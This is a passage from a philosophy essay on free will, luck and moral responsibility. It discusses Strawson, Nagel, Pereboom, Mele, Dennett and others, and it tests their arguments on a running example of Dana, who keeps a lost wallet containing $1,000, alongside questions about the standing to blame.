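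The conclusion requires only that Henry was able to act otherwise at *some* point. Van Inwagen imagines a dispatcher sending an ambulance driver to 778 Dowling Street. The driver repeats the address correctly but goes to 78 Downing Street, and the patient dies. He had taken methamphetamine, and a doctor testifies that he could not have remembered an unfamiliar address for more than two minutes. By the time he set off, he was probably unable to drive to the right house, yet we blame him because he took the drug voluntarily and knew what it did to him. If the principle of alternate possibilities is about the moment of the act, this case refutes it, even though no watcher is involved. The case does not refute van Inwagen's own conclusion, because the driver could have refused the drug.

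### Does right advice require ability?

Van Inwagen tests the third step with his own example of a watcher. Nellie, a neurosurgeon, wants Henry to go to Camp David. If he decides to stay at home, she will make him change his mind. Henry goes of his own accord, and she does nothing. Van Inwagen accepts that Henry was unable to feed the cat in this case, and that "You should stay at home and feed the cat" was therefore not the right advice. An adviser who knew about Nellie could hardly recommend something he knew Henry was unable to do.

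A follower of Frankfurt can reverse the argument. Henry seems just as much at fault with Nellie in the story as without her, since she never affected him, so one of the argument's steps must be false. Van Inwagen has a partial answer. Nellie waits for Henry's decision, so he could still have decided to stay, and perhaps his fault is that he didn't. But if Nellie acted on an earlier sign, as Black does, Henry would lack even this option, and van Inwagen would have to say that Henry did nothing he shouldn't have done on that occasion. Many people will find this harder to accept than the idea that we can sometimes blame someone for an act we couldn't sensibly have advised against. Advice is meant to help someone choose, so there is no point in recommending what can't happen. But when we blame Henry afterwards, we may be asking only why he left the cat.

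"Ought implies can", the principle behind the third step, also has awkward cases. Suppose Dana spends the $1,000 before the owner asks for it back. She has no money, yet it seems she ought to return it. Van Inwagen could reply that the right advice now is to apologise and repay it as soon as she can, and that her fault was spending it. He treats the ambulance driver the same way, and it seems a fair answer.

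A compatibilist can accept the whole argument, because it leaves open what kind of ability advice requires. Your friend's recommendation was absurd because you lacked the money and the time. If you had had both, his advice could have been right even if he knew you would ignore it. Likewise, "You should return it" seems good advice for Dana, who has the owner's address and could walk to the post office. The advice isn't wrong just because she is going to reject it, even if her rejection is determined. Van Inwagen also needs the consequence argument to apply his conclusion to a determined Dana. He says that whether determinism removes ability is a separate problem.

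A sceptic like Pereboom thinks that people can deliberate and ask for advice even if determinism is true. On his account, Dana can deliberate sensibly as long as she isn't certain what she will do and believes that she would act on whatever she judged best. That explains why she would ask Eli what to do, but it leaves Pereboom with the question of whether "You should return it" is true. He relies mainly on judgments about what is good and bad, and accepts that judgments about what people ought to do may be harder to defend. So even if van Inwagen is right, a sceptic can still say that it would have been better if Dana had returned the wallet.

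If Dana was unable to return the wallet that day, van Inwagen's conclusion leads us to look for her fault in what she did earlier. He allows that a person's fault may lie in a long series of acts in adolescence that left her unable to resist certain temptations. The ambulance driver knew what the drug would do, but a girl of 14 who keeps the change from her mother's shopping has little idea that she may be making herself unable to return a wallet one day.

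## Whether responsibility needs control over who one became

Tracing Dana's fault back to her adolescence raises the same question about her choices then. At 14 she already had a temperament, a family and a brain that she hadn't chosen, and these shaped the choices that formed her adult character. Many sceptics think this is what gives the full swap its force. With Dana's make-up, Eli would have kept the wallet, and neither of them chose their make-up. This argument doesn't depend on alternatives, so it would hold even if Frankfurt is right that responsibility doesn't require them. Free will here means being the source of one's acts, and the dispute is about how far back the source has to go.

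### The Basic Argument

The best-known version comes from the British philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, who calls it the Basic Argument. Applied to the wallet, it goes like this:

1. When Dana acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including what she wants, values and believes.
2. So to be truly responsible for keeping the wallet, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in the respects that led her to keep it.
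3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. But she could make such a choice only in the light of preferences, values or ideals that she already had.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must be truly responsible for those earlier values too, so she must have chosen them in the light of still earlier ones.
6. This never ends. She would have to complete an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.
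7. So she isn't truly responsible for keeping the wallet, and nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Suppose Dana kept the money because she puts her own needs well ahead of a stranger's. Perhaps she decided to live that way at 20, after friends had let her down. She decided this because she already thought loyalty was for fools, a view she reached at 15 by reflecting on attitudes she had picked up at home at 10. If we keep tracing her reasons back, we reach a small child who had chosen nothing about herself.

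This argument does not depend on determinism. If a random event in Dana's brain had given her one of her values, she would be no more responsible for it than if her parents had. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. Dana might decide at 30 to become more honest, and succeed. But her wish to change, how she went about it and how far she succeeded would all come from what she was already like, or from chance.

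Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that justice could send some people to eternal torment in hell and others to bliss in heaven. One can understand this without believing in hell. *The Bounds of Freedom*, a later paper, describes the same thing more plainly: if people have this kind of responsibility, punishing them can be fair without any practical justification. This is very nearly what basic desert means. Strawson thinks that if nobody has true responsibility, punishing people for their actions is ultimately exactly as just as punishing them for their natural hair colour.

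### Resisting the second step

Strawson says that an opponent has to reject step 2. Kane, the libertarian, appears to accept it. He thinks that people help to make themselves through undetermined self-forming choices. Strawson raises the familiar objection about luck: Dana's existing character would shape her effort to choose well, and chance would determine the rest.

Another way to resist Strawson's argument is to separate the self that decides from the character that inclines it. This brings back the inner chooser from the full swap, and Strawson answers that this chooser would also have a nature it wasn't responsible for.

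Hartman (2022), in *Free Will and Moral Luck*, denies that people must be responsible for their character to be responsible for what they do. He thinks responsibility emerges from conditions for which nobody is responsible. A child gradually learns right from wrong and gains the relevant kind of control over her actions. At some point she does something for which she is slightly responsible, although she isn't responsible for the character that led her to do it.

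Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003) supports this answer with a parody. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so if there had ever been a mammal, there would have been an infinite line of them. But there have been only finitely many mammals, so there have never been any. Mammals do exist, so we reject the first premise and accept that they developed by small steps from animals that were not mammals. Responsible adults may likewise develop by small steps from children who aren't responsible.

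The parody shows that a regress argument like Strawson's can fail, but not that his does. We have independent evidence that mammals exist, whereas Strawson disputes that true responsibility does. He never denied that growing up makes children more competent, and he could ask why competence should make anyone *deserve* to suffer.

He defends step 2 by saying that it seems obvious once people reflect. He reports that the argument convinces almost all his students, and that only two had rejected it in fifteen years. But Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand that people create themselves. For example, we are reluctant to blame a woman for stepping on our toes once we learn that someone pushed her, yet we readily blame selfish people without asking how they became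 selfish.

### Nagel's four kinds of luck

Thomas Nagel's influential essay *Moral Luck* (1979) examines this conflict in common sense. It starts from Kant's view that good or bad luck should not affect how we judge a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the underlying idea the Control Principle: we can properly assess people morally only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. "Luck" in this debate usually means anything beyond the person's control. Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck.

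| Kind of luck | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resultant | How an act turns out | The owner of Dana's wallet barely misses the $1,000, or loses his flat for want of it |
| Circumstantial | The situations a person faces | Dana walked down the street where the wallet lay, and Eli took another |
| Constitutive | Character, temperament and capacities | Dana is impatient and slow to think of strangers |
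| Causal | How earlier events determine what a person does | The past and the laws of nature fixed Dana's choice, if determinism is true |

Constitutive luck comes from genes, parents, friends and other influences that shape people before they can do anything about them. It matters when we judge character, as when we call someone a coward, and when we judge particular acts, as when a man runs away out of cowardice instead of saving his child. It can also work in a person's favour. Hartman imagines a woman who would never drive home drunk because a drunk driver killed her father when she was young. She formed this policy without being aware of it, and she had no more control over having such a childhood than other people had over not having one. Eli may have become honest in a similar way.

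If we apply the Control Principle strictly, we have to set aside each kind of luck in turn. If we ignore what happened to the owner, we can still judge Dana for keeping the wallet. If we also ignore the fact that she found it, we can judge her only for what she was disposed to do. But her disposition depends on her character, and if we set that aside too, nothing is left to judge. Nagel wrote that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point".

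Unlike Strawson, Nagel did not conclude that nobody is truly responsible. He also kept the demand for a morality free of luck, and thought the resulting paradox has no solution, because we can't help treating people as agents even though their actions look like mere events as we learn more about what caused them. Bernard Williams, whose paper on the subject prompted Nagel's, thought we should give up the demand if only someone who had created herself out of nothing could meet it.

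### Levy: no way to undo the luck

Some compatibilists agree with the sceptic that a person isn't responsible for acting on a character she simply ended up with, but think she can make it her own over the years by strengthening some of its traits and weakening others. In *Hard Luck* (2011), Neil Levy argues that this can't work, because the acts by which people shape themselves are also matters of luck. He calls this argument the Luck Pincer.

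Suppose that at 20 Dana had a chance to hand in some lost money, which would have made her a little more honest. If her existing values clearly favoured keeping it, her choice was a matter of constitutive luck. If her reasons were more evenly balanced, something about the moment tipped them, such as her mood or what happened to catch her attention, and that is circumstantial luck. She may already have changed her values through earlier acts, but those acts depended on luck in the same way. So she could never have shaped her character entirely free of luck.

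Hartman replies that these compatibilists should stop requiring people to undo their constitutive luck before they can act freely. Without this requirement, Levy needs a separate argument that unchosen character rules out responsibility. Levy has admitted that he can't say what about luck undermines responsibility, except by pointing to clear cases and common intuitions. He also grants that luck of these kinds doesn't reduce people's control over their actions, which is a large concession if free will is the control that responsibility requires. His argument is effective against compatibilists who share these intuitions, but gives others little reason to adopt them.

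### Sapolsky's case from biology

Robert Sapolsky's *Determined* (2023) supplies the biological detail that philosophers usually leave out. He lists things people can't decide: the sights and sounds around them, their hormone levels on a given morning, past traumas, their parents' income, conditions in the womb, their genes, and whether their ancestors were farmers or herders. He concludes that we are "nothing more or less than the cumulative biological and environmental luck" that has brought us to any moment.

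The book also describes a swap, between a graduate and a man Sapolsky sees collecting rubbish at a university graduation. If each had started life with the other's genes, womb and childhood, they would have changed places. Because this swap happens at the beginning of life rather than at the moment of choice, it shows more clearly than Harris's how much people are shaped by what happened before they could choose anything.

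Fischer, reviewing *Determined*, objects that Sapolsky defines free will so that determinism rules it out, and then devotes the book to defending determinism. Fischer finds no argument in the book against any compatibilist account. He says the story of the graduate and the rubbish collector only illustrates what would follow if determinism were true. We would still need to ask whether the two act freely in the lives they actually lead.

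Sapolsky also argues from history. People stopped blaming those who had epilepsy or schizophrenia as they learned the causes, and he expects blame to disappear altogether as we learn the causes of everything else. Fischer calls this a hasty generalisation. Research on epilepsy showed that a particular kind of cause takes away a person's control, not that every cause does.

In a critical review of Sapolsky's book, the historian Jessica Riskin objected that free will is a philosophical question and not a scientific one. The philosopher Kieran Setiya (2025), in *Reader's Digest*, agreed, but thought that she missed the main issue, which is whether determinism is compatible with freedom, and so implicitly conceded that if Sapolsky is right about determinism, he is right about free will. Clark, a sympathetic reader, thinks in *What's Wrong With Determinism?* that accepting the book's determinism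 can contribute to moral progress.

Fischer acknowledges that a reader immersed in Sapolsky's details about hormones and neurons begins to feel carried along, like a raft on an ocean current. He suspects that this feeling of helplessness is a framing effect, produced by the way Sapolsky presents the facts. The details do matter in particular cases, since a childhood of hunger or fear may leave someone with less self-control and so deserving less blame. But Strawson's argument doesn't need them, since he would say that a person with an ideal childhood didn't choose it either.

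### Does an ordinary brain excuse as a tumour does?

In *Free Will*, Harris tries to connect the particular cases with the general one through a series of killings. One killer is a man of 25 with loving parents who shoots a stranger "just for the fun of it". Another is the same, except that doctors find a tumour the size of a golf ball in a part of his brain that controls emotion and impulses. Most people feel that the tumour makes a great difference to his responsibility. Harris answers that a disorder is just a special case of physical events causing thoughts and actions, so understanding the ordinary brain would be "as exculpatory as finding a tumor in it".

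Nahmias objects that this ignores the difference between normal and abnormal brain function. A tumour that excuses someone does so by damaging his capacity to deliberate and control himself. In Dana's case, the ordinary workings of her brain are her deliberation and self-control. Nahmias thinks people have free will in degrees, depending on how much capacity they have for deliberation and self-control and how much opportunity they have to use it. He expects science to show that we have less free will than we suppose.

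To test the two explanations, suppose Dana has a brain tumour that does no damage of this kind but improves her memory. Because of it, she remembers that the wallet's owner once cheated her sister, thinks carefully and decides to keep the money. She had no control over the tumour, and it helped to cause the theft, but it is hard to see why it should excuse her. If it doesn't, then tumours excuse people by impairing them, and most people's brains don't impair them in that way.

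Harris can answer that a tumour changes our reaction only because it makes a cause visible, and that we would feel the same about the healthy killer if we could see the causes in his brain as clearly. We may well feel that way, but this would be a reason to stop blaming him only if we were reacting to the mere existence of a cause, which Nahmias denies. Some sceptics don't rely on the comparison. The philosopher Bruce Waller agrees that ordinary wrongdoers are competent and make their own choices, but still thinks it unfair to blame them.

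### Manipulated people

Pereboom has a more careful way of getting from abnormal causes to ordinary ones. In his four-case argument, which he set out in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and later revised, a man called Plum murders a woman called White for selfish reasons. The cases can be adapted to the wallet:

1. Neuroscientists have a device that acts on Dana's brain. Just before she starts to think about the wallet, they use it to make her reasoning strongly self-interested, and this determines that she will keep the money.
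2. The neuroscientists programmed Dana at the start of her life, so that she often reasons selfishly. This determines that she will keep the money.
3. Nobody has touched her brain, but her family and community trained her to reason selfishly when she was too young to resist. This determines that she will keep the money.
4. Dana grew up in the ordinary way, and the past and the laws of nature determine that she will keep the money.

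In every case, Dana meets the conditions compatibilists usually set. She acts on a desire she endorses, without compulsion, and she would have acted differently if she had seen certain other reasons. Pereboom expects us to agree that she isn't responsible in the basic desert sense in case 1. He then finds no difference between consecutive cases that could make her responsible in one but not the other, so he concludes that she isn't responsible in case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond her control determine what she does in all four cases.

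A compatibilist looking for a relevant difference might say that Dana is little more than a puppet in case 1. This would not explain case 2, where the scientists do nothing after she is born and she thinks for herself as well as anyone.

Perhaps what matters is having one's values replaced. Hartman describes a gentle man called Vic, whose virtues a neuroscientist turns into vices while he sleeps. When he wakes, Vic commits a murder that his new vices fully explain. Many compatibilists say that he isn't to blame, because he has had no chance to strengthen or weaken his new values himself. But Dana in case 2 never had any other values to replace, and she has had as long as anyone to live with hers.

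Or perhaps it matters that the scientists are using Dana to achieve a purpose. Pereboom replies that Dana would seem no more responsible if we replaced them with a machine that nobody designed.

Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), leaves even less room for a difference between a designed agent and an ordinary one. In a deterministic universe, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows all the facts and laws, and works out how to assemble a zygote (a fertilised egg) that will grow into a man called Ernie who will bring about the event. Ernie grows up normally, with excellent self-control, and thirty years later he thinks the matter over and does what Diana planned. The first premise is that, because of how his zygote came to exist, Ernie isn't responsible for what he does. The second is that there is no significant difference between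 his zygote and any other in a deterministic universe. If both are true, determinism rules out responsibility. Mele doesn't endorse this conclusion and finds the question hard to decide.

The better compatibilist reply here is to accept that the manipulated person is responsible. Fischer starts from an ordinary case, in which a couple conceive a child who grows up to be responsible for what he does. Adding that a goddess intended all this changes nothing about him or his deliberation, so Ernie is responsible too. Michael McKenna treats Pereboom's cases in the same way. He starts with case 4, where it is at least not obvious that Dana lacks responsibility, and works back to case 1. If no step makes a difference, it isn't obvious that she lacks responsibility in case 1 either.

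Pereboom answers that in everyday life we don't notice the causes of what people do, and that case 1 makes us notice them. But case 1 is also science fiction, and people have no practice judging such cases. Whether we should reason from case 1 to case 4 or the reverse therefore depends on which case we judge more reliably.

Hartman points to an argument by Taylor Cyr that gives compatibilists a further reason to accept responsibility in the strange cases. Anyone who rejects Strawson's second step must say that a young person can be responsible for her first free act, though she did nothing to produce the character behind it. Vic did nothing to produce his new character either, and he has more knowledge and self-control than she does. So if she is responsible to some degree, he should be too. Many people will find it hard to believe that Vic, who was gentle until then, is to blame for a murder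 on his first morning as a vicious man. The conclusion is a little easier to accept because he need not be fully responsible, and the neuroscientist is surely to blame as well.

### Dennett's threshold and Waller's objection

Dennett accepts that luck decides who becomes a competent adult, but he thinks people who reach a certain level of rationality and self-control are responsible for what they do, however they got there. He also thinks competent adults have a duty to maintain and develop their abilities. In a passage that Lemos quotes, Dennett says that Harris can take credit for doing this well, "not Ultimate credit, whatever that might be, but partial credit".

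Waller calls this a plateau argument, and objects with the story of Ann and Barbara. Each has promised to help a friend move house and is tempted to spend the weekend at the beach instead. Both are competent by Dennett's standard. Ann thinks briefly and goes to the beach. Barbara thinks for longer, remembers some relevant facts and keeps her promise. If Ann had gone on thinking, she would have remembered them too. Waller argues that, on a scientific view of the world, something must have caused one to deliberate well and the other badly, and that given her character and situation Ann couldn't have made the better choice. He doesn't deny that the choice was hers or that it was a bad one, but he thinks it unfair to blame her. He thinks the plateau view seems fair only because its defenders decline to look at the causes.

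In his review of Waller's *Against Moral Responsibility*, Dennett (2012) answers that many fair rules ignore small differences. In most American states nobody may drive alone before sixteen, however mature they are. In baseball, a ball that travels 350 feet may be a home run while one that travels 348 feet is an easy catch. People draw sharp lines like these because the lines make a worthwhile activity possible. Holding competent adults responsible, he argues, makes promises, contracts and civil society possible, and nearly everyone would choose to live under such a system, though anyone who refuses can be a hermit.

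In Clark, Dennett and Waller's *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"*, Waller replies that people who dislike football can play something else, but nobody can reasonably be expected to leave human society. Agreeing to rules when there is no alternative doesn't show that they are fair. He thinks Dennett has at most shown that the system is fair *enough*. He adds that people who benefit from a system that isn't quite fair tend to persuade themselves that everyone gets what they deserve, and then stop asking why some people do worse than others. Waller admits that he has no complete system to replace it.

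Dennett also argues that luck tends to average out over a lifetime. If a head start or a handicap decided the outcome for only 3 million people in a population of 300 million, luck would average out for the other 99%. He chose these figures to show that the claim is possible, and gives no evidence that they are roughly accurate. Even if they were, good luck elsewhere in Dana's life would not explain why it is fair to blame her for this choice.

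The two disagree less than their tone suggests. Dennett agrees that nobody is guilty "in the eyes of God", and says his idea of just deserts rests on the good that the whole system does. That isn't basic desert, so Tom Clark, the third participant, thinks Dennett should stop speaking of just deserts. The case of Ann and Barbara is a harder problem for compatibilists who believe in basic desert, because they can't defend the threshold by its benefits. They have to say that Ann's competence in itself makes her deserve blame. Lemos, a libertarian, thinks they can't do this if determinism is true.

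### Can anyone be lucky to be who they are?

Harris says that luck is decisive, and Nagel includes character among the things that luck affects. But if nobody existed before Dana had her character, it is hard to see who was unlucky to get it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher wrote that "identity must precede luck" and concluded that a person can be lucky in what happens to her but not in who she is.

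This objection is strongest for traits that Dana couldn't have lacked. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, notes that we can't coherently ask what someone would have done without a trait essential to being that person. But few traits seem essential in this way. Dana would still have been Dana if a good teacher had made her more patient when she was seven, so we can say she was unlucky not to have had such a teacher.

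Andrew Latus, who defended the idea of constitutive luck in 2003, thought that lack of control was a poor definition of luck. Nobody controls whether the sun rises, but it would be odd to call ourselves lucky that it rose this morning. Levy agrees, and distinguishes luck that involves chance from luck that doesn't. He defines the second kind by comparing a person with other people. Someone born with an unusually quick mind is lucky because it matters to her, she had no control over it, and most people don't have one. She didn't have to exist beforehand or be at any risk of being born slow. By this test, Dana can be unlucky in her temperament even if she could never have had another.

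The comparison makes sense of constitutive luck, but it also makes such luck less universal than sceptics need. If Dana's temperament is about average, she is neither lucky nor unlucky to have it, though she had no more control over it than anyone else. A sceptic who wants a conclusion about everyone should therefore talk about control. Strawson concedes that speaking of luck here is somewhat odd, and uses the word only because it makes his point clearly. Hartman thinks Nagel's problem can be stated without the word too. The question is then whether it is fair to blame Dana, who certainly exists *now*, for acting on a character she didn't create.

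### If responsibility did require ultimate authorship

If, as Strawson argues, true responsibility requires people to have ultimately created their own characters, then nobody is truly responsible for anything, and no discovery in physics or biology could change that. Even if determinism were false, or people had the special causal power that some libertarians believe in, they would still have some unchosen nature. Dana, a compulsive thief and a man with a gun to his head all equally fail to meet Strawson's requirement, so any reason for treating them differently must come from something else.

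Strawson agrees with compatibilists that ordinary adults are, in an important sense, fully responsible for what they do, and says he has nothing to add to their account of it. He denies only that this kind of responsibility could make punishment ultimately just.

Most compatibilists agree that ultimate authorship is impossible, so they don't require it for responsibility. Nahmias accuses Harris of defining free will so that nobody could have it, and adds that authors can create things even though earlier causes made them the authors they are. Strawson replies that an idea can be contradictory and still be what people have in mind. We know there are no round squares because we understand the phrase, and he thinks we can likewise see that ultimate responsibility is impossible because we know what it would be. If people's ordinary idea of desert includes ultimate responsibility, compatibilists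 are defending something else under the same name.

As part of his evidence that people have this idea of ultimate responsibility, Strawson describes an everyday choice. You are about to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note when you see someone collecting for Oxfam on the shop steps. It seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you, and that you will be ultimately responsible for it. Strawson says this feeling survives even in people who accept his argument. A compatibilist can instead say that what you do next depends on you because it depends on what you now decide. You are wondering what to do with the ten pounds, and probably not how you came to care about cake or charity.

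## Whether "I would have done the same" removes blame

Even people who think ordinary adults can deserve blame tend to hesitate when told, "You would have done the same." If Dana's friend says this to Eli, the friend may mean that Dana has an excuse, that Eli is just as blameworthy, or that he is in no position to blame her, whatever she deserves. These conclusions need different arguments. If Eli is as dishonest as Dana, for example, that counts against him but doesn't excuse her.

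### An excuse for Dana

Suppose a man with a gun had ordered Dana to keep the wallet. She could then say that anyone would have kept it, and Eli would have to agree. Knowles explains that this works as an excuse because, if everyone in her situation would have kept the wallet, however virtuous they were, her keeping it reveals nothing about her in particular and gives Eli no reason to think worse of her.

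There was no gunman, so the friend can say only that anyone *exactly like Dana* would have kept the wallet. Part of being exactly like Dana is caring more about $1,000 than about its owner, which is what Eli holds against her. Knowles thinks the remark sounds more like an admission of guilt than an excuse. The excuse works only if "anyone" includes people with better values than hers, so Knowles holds only the outer situation fixed, as he does in his account of possibility.

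A sceptic may grant that Dana's act shows she is selfish but deny that she is to blame for being selfish. Knowles finds this contradictory, which seems too strong. Someone can think Dana is selfish, and keep an eye on his wallet around her, without thinking she deserves to suffer for it. But the sceptic then needs an argument about how Dana became selfish, which the swap doesn't supply.

The friend might instead say that Eli would have turned out like Dana if he had grown up as she did. Patrick Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, points out that the friend could say this to anybody, so it is a claim about Dana's circumstances. If everyone who had her childhood would have turned out the same way, it may not be fair to expect her to have turned out differently. This could be a real excuse, but it depends on a strong factual claim. If half the children who grew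 up as she did would have returned the wallet, her childhood may make her less blameworthy, but it doesn't clear her. And if the friend says only that Eli would have kept the wallet if he were as corrupt as Dana, Eli can agree and ask why that matters, since he isn't as corrupt as she is.

People more often say that *almost* anyone would have done the same. Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, denies that this is enough for an excuse, because wrongdoers are sometimes in the majority. Even if most people would have obeyed Milgram's experimenter, those who did may still be to blame. She thinks people can still use the remark to remind a critic how hard it was to do the right thing, which is a reason to be more forgiving. They can also use it to suggest that the wrong is too small to make a fuss about, like taking a pen home from the office. Dana could perhaps use it in the first way,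 since she was behind on her rent, but $1,000 is too much for the second.

### The same question in court

Criminal courts also ask what someone else would have done in the defendant's place, and the law has to specify which of the defendant's characteristics and circumstances that person shares. In England, section 54 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 reduces murder to manslaughter for some people who killed after losing their self-control. The jury considers whether a person of the defendant's sex and age, with "a normal degree of tolerance and self-restraint", might have reacted in a similar way in the defendant's circumstances. Those circumstances can include years of abuse by the person who died, but they exclude anything, such as a short temper, that matters only because it affects the defendant's general capacity for tolerance or self-restraint.

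The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for the states, has a similar test for duress. A defendant has a defence if someone coerced him into the crime by using or threatening unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation" would have been unable to resist. Under the Institute's commentary, his situation includes his size, strength, age and health, but not his temperament.

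These are situation swaps with an ordinary person in place of Eli. A court applying the same idea to the wallet would ask whether a person of ordinary honesty, a month behind on the rent, would have kept it, not whether someone with Dana's values would have.

Such tests can be hard on a defendant who is much more timid than most people. She may have resisted as long as she could, and the court will still convict her because a firmer person would have held out. German lawyers have argued for decades over a related problem. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice described criminal guilt as blame for deciding to do wrong when the offender could have decided to act lawfully. Many scholars object that no trial can establish whether a particular person could have decided differently at that moment, and propose asking whether an average person in his place could have. Their critics answer that another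 person's ability doesn't show that the offender had it. But if most people would have held out, and nothing in the offender's health or history sets him apart, a court has some reason to think he could have held out too.

List quotes the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who writes that criminals "should always be treated as incapable of having acted otherwise." List agrees that it would be wrong to blame, let alone punish, someone who could not have acted otherwise, but he thinks offenders usually do have alternatives, as his agent-level account defines them. He opposes retributive punishment for separate reasons and prefers to give more weight to restorative justice. So a court that found no excuse for Dana could order her to repay the money rather than make her suffer.

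### George and Georg

The friend may mean that Eli is no better than Dana, because he too would have kept the wallet if he had found it. In that case they differ only by luck, since Eli happened to take another street. Some philosophers would conclude that he is as blameworthy as she is, even though he has never kept a wallet.

Michael Zimmerman argues for a conclusion of this kind with an example of two assassins, which *Moral Luck Defended* (Hanna 2012) discusses at length. George shoots his target dead. Georg is just like him, but a truck blocks his view and he can't take the shot. Neither man controlled the truck, so Zimmerman thinks it can't make one more culpable than the other.

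This alone doesn't make Georg as culpable as a murderer, because we could equally say that George is no worse than a man who killed nobody. Hanna points out that the same reasoning would clear every wrongdoer, since any of them could have had a double who was lucky enough not to do the wrong. Zimmerman avoids this result by arguing that Georg is as culpable as George because Georg would have freely killed the target if the truck had not been there. On this view, learning that Eli would have kept the wallet raises his guilt to Dana's level and leaves hers unchanged.

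Zimmerman also applies the idea to character. Hartman, in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, illustrates this with Henry, a timid man who walks away when someone insults him. If Henry's upbringing had made him hot-tempered, he would have freely attacked that person. Zimmerman's view implies that Henry deserves praise for walking away and also blame because of the attack he would have made. By the same reasoning, Eli is to blame for whatever he would have done with Dana's temperament. Zimmerman admits that his view "opens up the floodgates". Hartman objects that a person might have faced infinitely many situations, so everyone would be infinitely blameworthy and infinitely praiseworthy. A janitor who would have become a chemist and cured cancer in some distant possible world would deserve as much praise as someone who actually cured it.

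Hanna finds a problem in more ordinary cases. Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids doing that. He is taking his promise seriously, and it is hard to believe that what he would do if he drove past makes him as culpable as someone who has broken a promise.

Zimmerman's defenders could say that a counterfactual counts against someone only if he can't control whether he ends up in the situation it describes. Jimmy can control this, so the counterfactual doesn't count against him. Hanna replies that if the McDonald's closed down, Jimmy would then become as culpable as a promise-breaker, because he could no longer control whether he drove past it while it was open. That is absurd, and it would make his guilt a matter of luck, which the theory was meant to rule out.

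Hanna suggests Georg seems so guilty partly because he is trying to kill someone and is stopped by luck. Eli has no plan to keep anyone's wallet. He is more like Jenny, who lives in a peaceful, isolated utopia but would collaborate if she lived under something like Nazi rule. Hanna thinks people are culpable when they don't respond well enough to reasons, and Jenny has no strong reason to worry about how she would behave under such a regime. Eli has more reason to think about what he would do with a lost wallet, since anyone may find one, but failing to think about it is a much smaller fault than keeping $1,000.

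The argument so far assumes that there is a fact about what Georg would have done. Many libertarians deny that such facts exist for free choices, so Zimmerman also considers a version that uses probability. Suppose there is a 0.99 probability that Georg would have freely killed his target. Zimmerman thinks Georg may bear 99% of George's responsibility, or it may be 99% likely that Georg bears all of it, and he leans towards the second conclusion.

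Hanna replies that "probably" can go in two places. If we say "It is probably the case that Georg would have fired," we still assume there may be a fact about what he would have done, which the libertarians deny. If we say "Georg would probably have fired," we avoid that assumption, but Zimmerman's conclusion no longer follows. The two men then differ in more than the truck, because George chose to fire and Georg might not have done so even with a clear view.

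Suppose no truck blocks Georg's shot, and at the last moment he decides not to take it. It was still true that he would probably fire, but nobody would call him 99% as responsible as George. Zimmerman could say that Georg was 99% as responsible until he made up his mind. People would then be guilty of whatever they were likely to do, and could clear themselves by not doing it. Hanna finds this absurd, especially when the probability is low. On this view, if Eli had a 70% chance of keeping the wallet, as Dana does in the replays, he would be 70% as blameworthy as she is, even though he has never seen the wallet.

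Eli should still think less of himself after learning that he would have kept it. But, as Hanna says, having a bad trait is usually not as bad as acting on it.

### Whether Eli may blame her

A person may deserve blame that a particular critic is in no position to give. Philosophers say that such a critic lacks *standing* to blame. G. A. Cohen, whose 2006 paper started much of the recent debate, observed that someone under criticism can deny, justify or excuse the act, or just reply, "Look who's talking!" In Isserow's example, Owen constantly drops litter and blames Olivia for tossing a cigarette butt out of a car window. Olivia did wrong, but she can fairly ask who Owen is to blame her.

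Dana's friend makes an odder accusation. Eli has never kept a wallet, but the friend says he is a hypocrite because he would have kept one. Philosophers call this subjunctive hypocrisy.

Todd thinks that people who would have done the same lack the standing to blame. His 2019 paper compares three shop owners, each furious that someone has stolen from him. Simon steals from other shops himself. Sebastian has set out to do so several times, but his car broke down or the shop was closed. Samuel has never tried, but only because he has no car and there are no suitable shops within walking distance, which he regrets. Todd thinks all three lack standing, because a difference in standing can't be just a matter of luck. None of them is committed to the values that condemn theft, which for Todd requires at least endorsing those values and being somewhat motivated to act on them.

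This makes Eli's standing depend on the values he actually has. "You would have done the same" can undermine it if the friend has evidence about Eli, such as the way he talks about other people's money, but not if the friend relies on the full swap, which replaces Eli's values with Dana's.

Isserow agrees that hypocrisy involves a lack of commitment, but she thinks it removes standing only if the critic has shown that lack in an act, a plan or a wish. She uses Nagel's example of a man who left Germany on business in 1930 and lived harmlessly in Argentina, but who would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. When this man learns what his former compatriots are doing, he is outraged, and Isserow thinks we should worry about him if he weren't. If an untested weakness removed his standing, many of us would lack it too, because Milgram's results suggest that ordinary people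 can do dreadful things under pressure. Doubts about Milgram's 65% figure make little difference here, because the argument requires only that a good many people would fail some such test. Some philosophers accept the conclusion that Isserow rejects. She reports that one of them, Piovarchy, argues that we lack standing to blame the people who obeyed Milgram.

She also imagines a husband, Adam, who discovers that his wife Amy has been cheating on him. A stranger who can see other possible worlds tells Adam that he cheats on Amy in the nearest one where he faces a similar temptation. Isserow thinks this might make him a little more forgiving, but that he could still blame Amy, especially if he had avoided temptation by taking more care than she did. Adam is then in much the same position as Jimmy.

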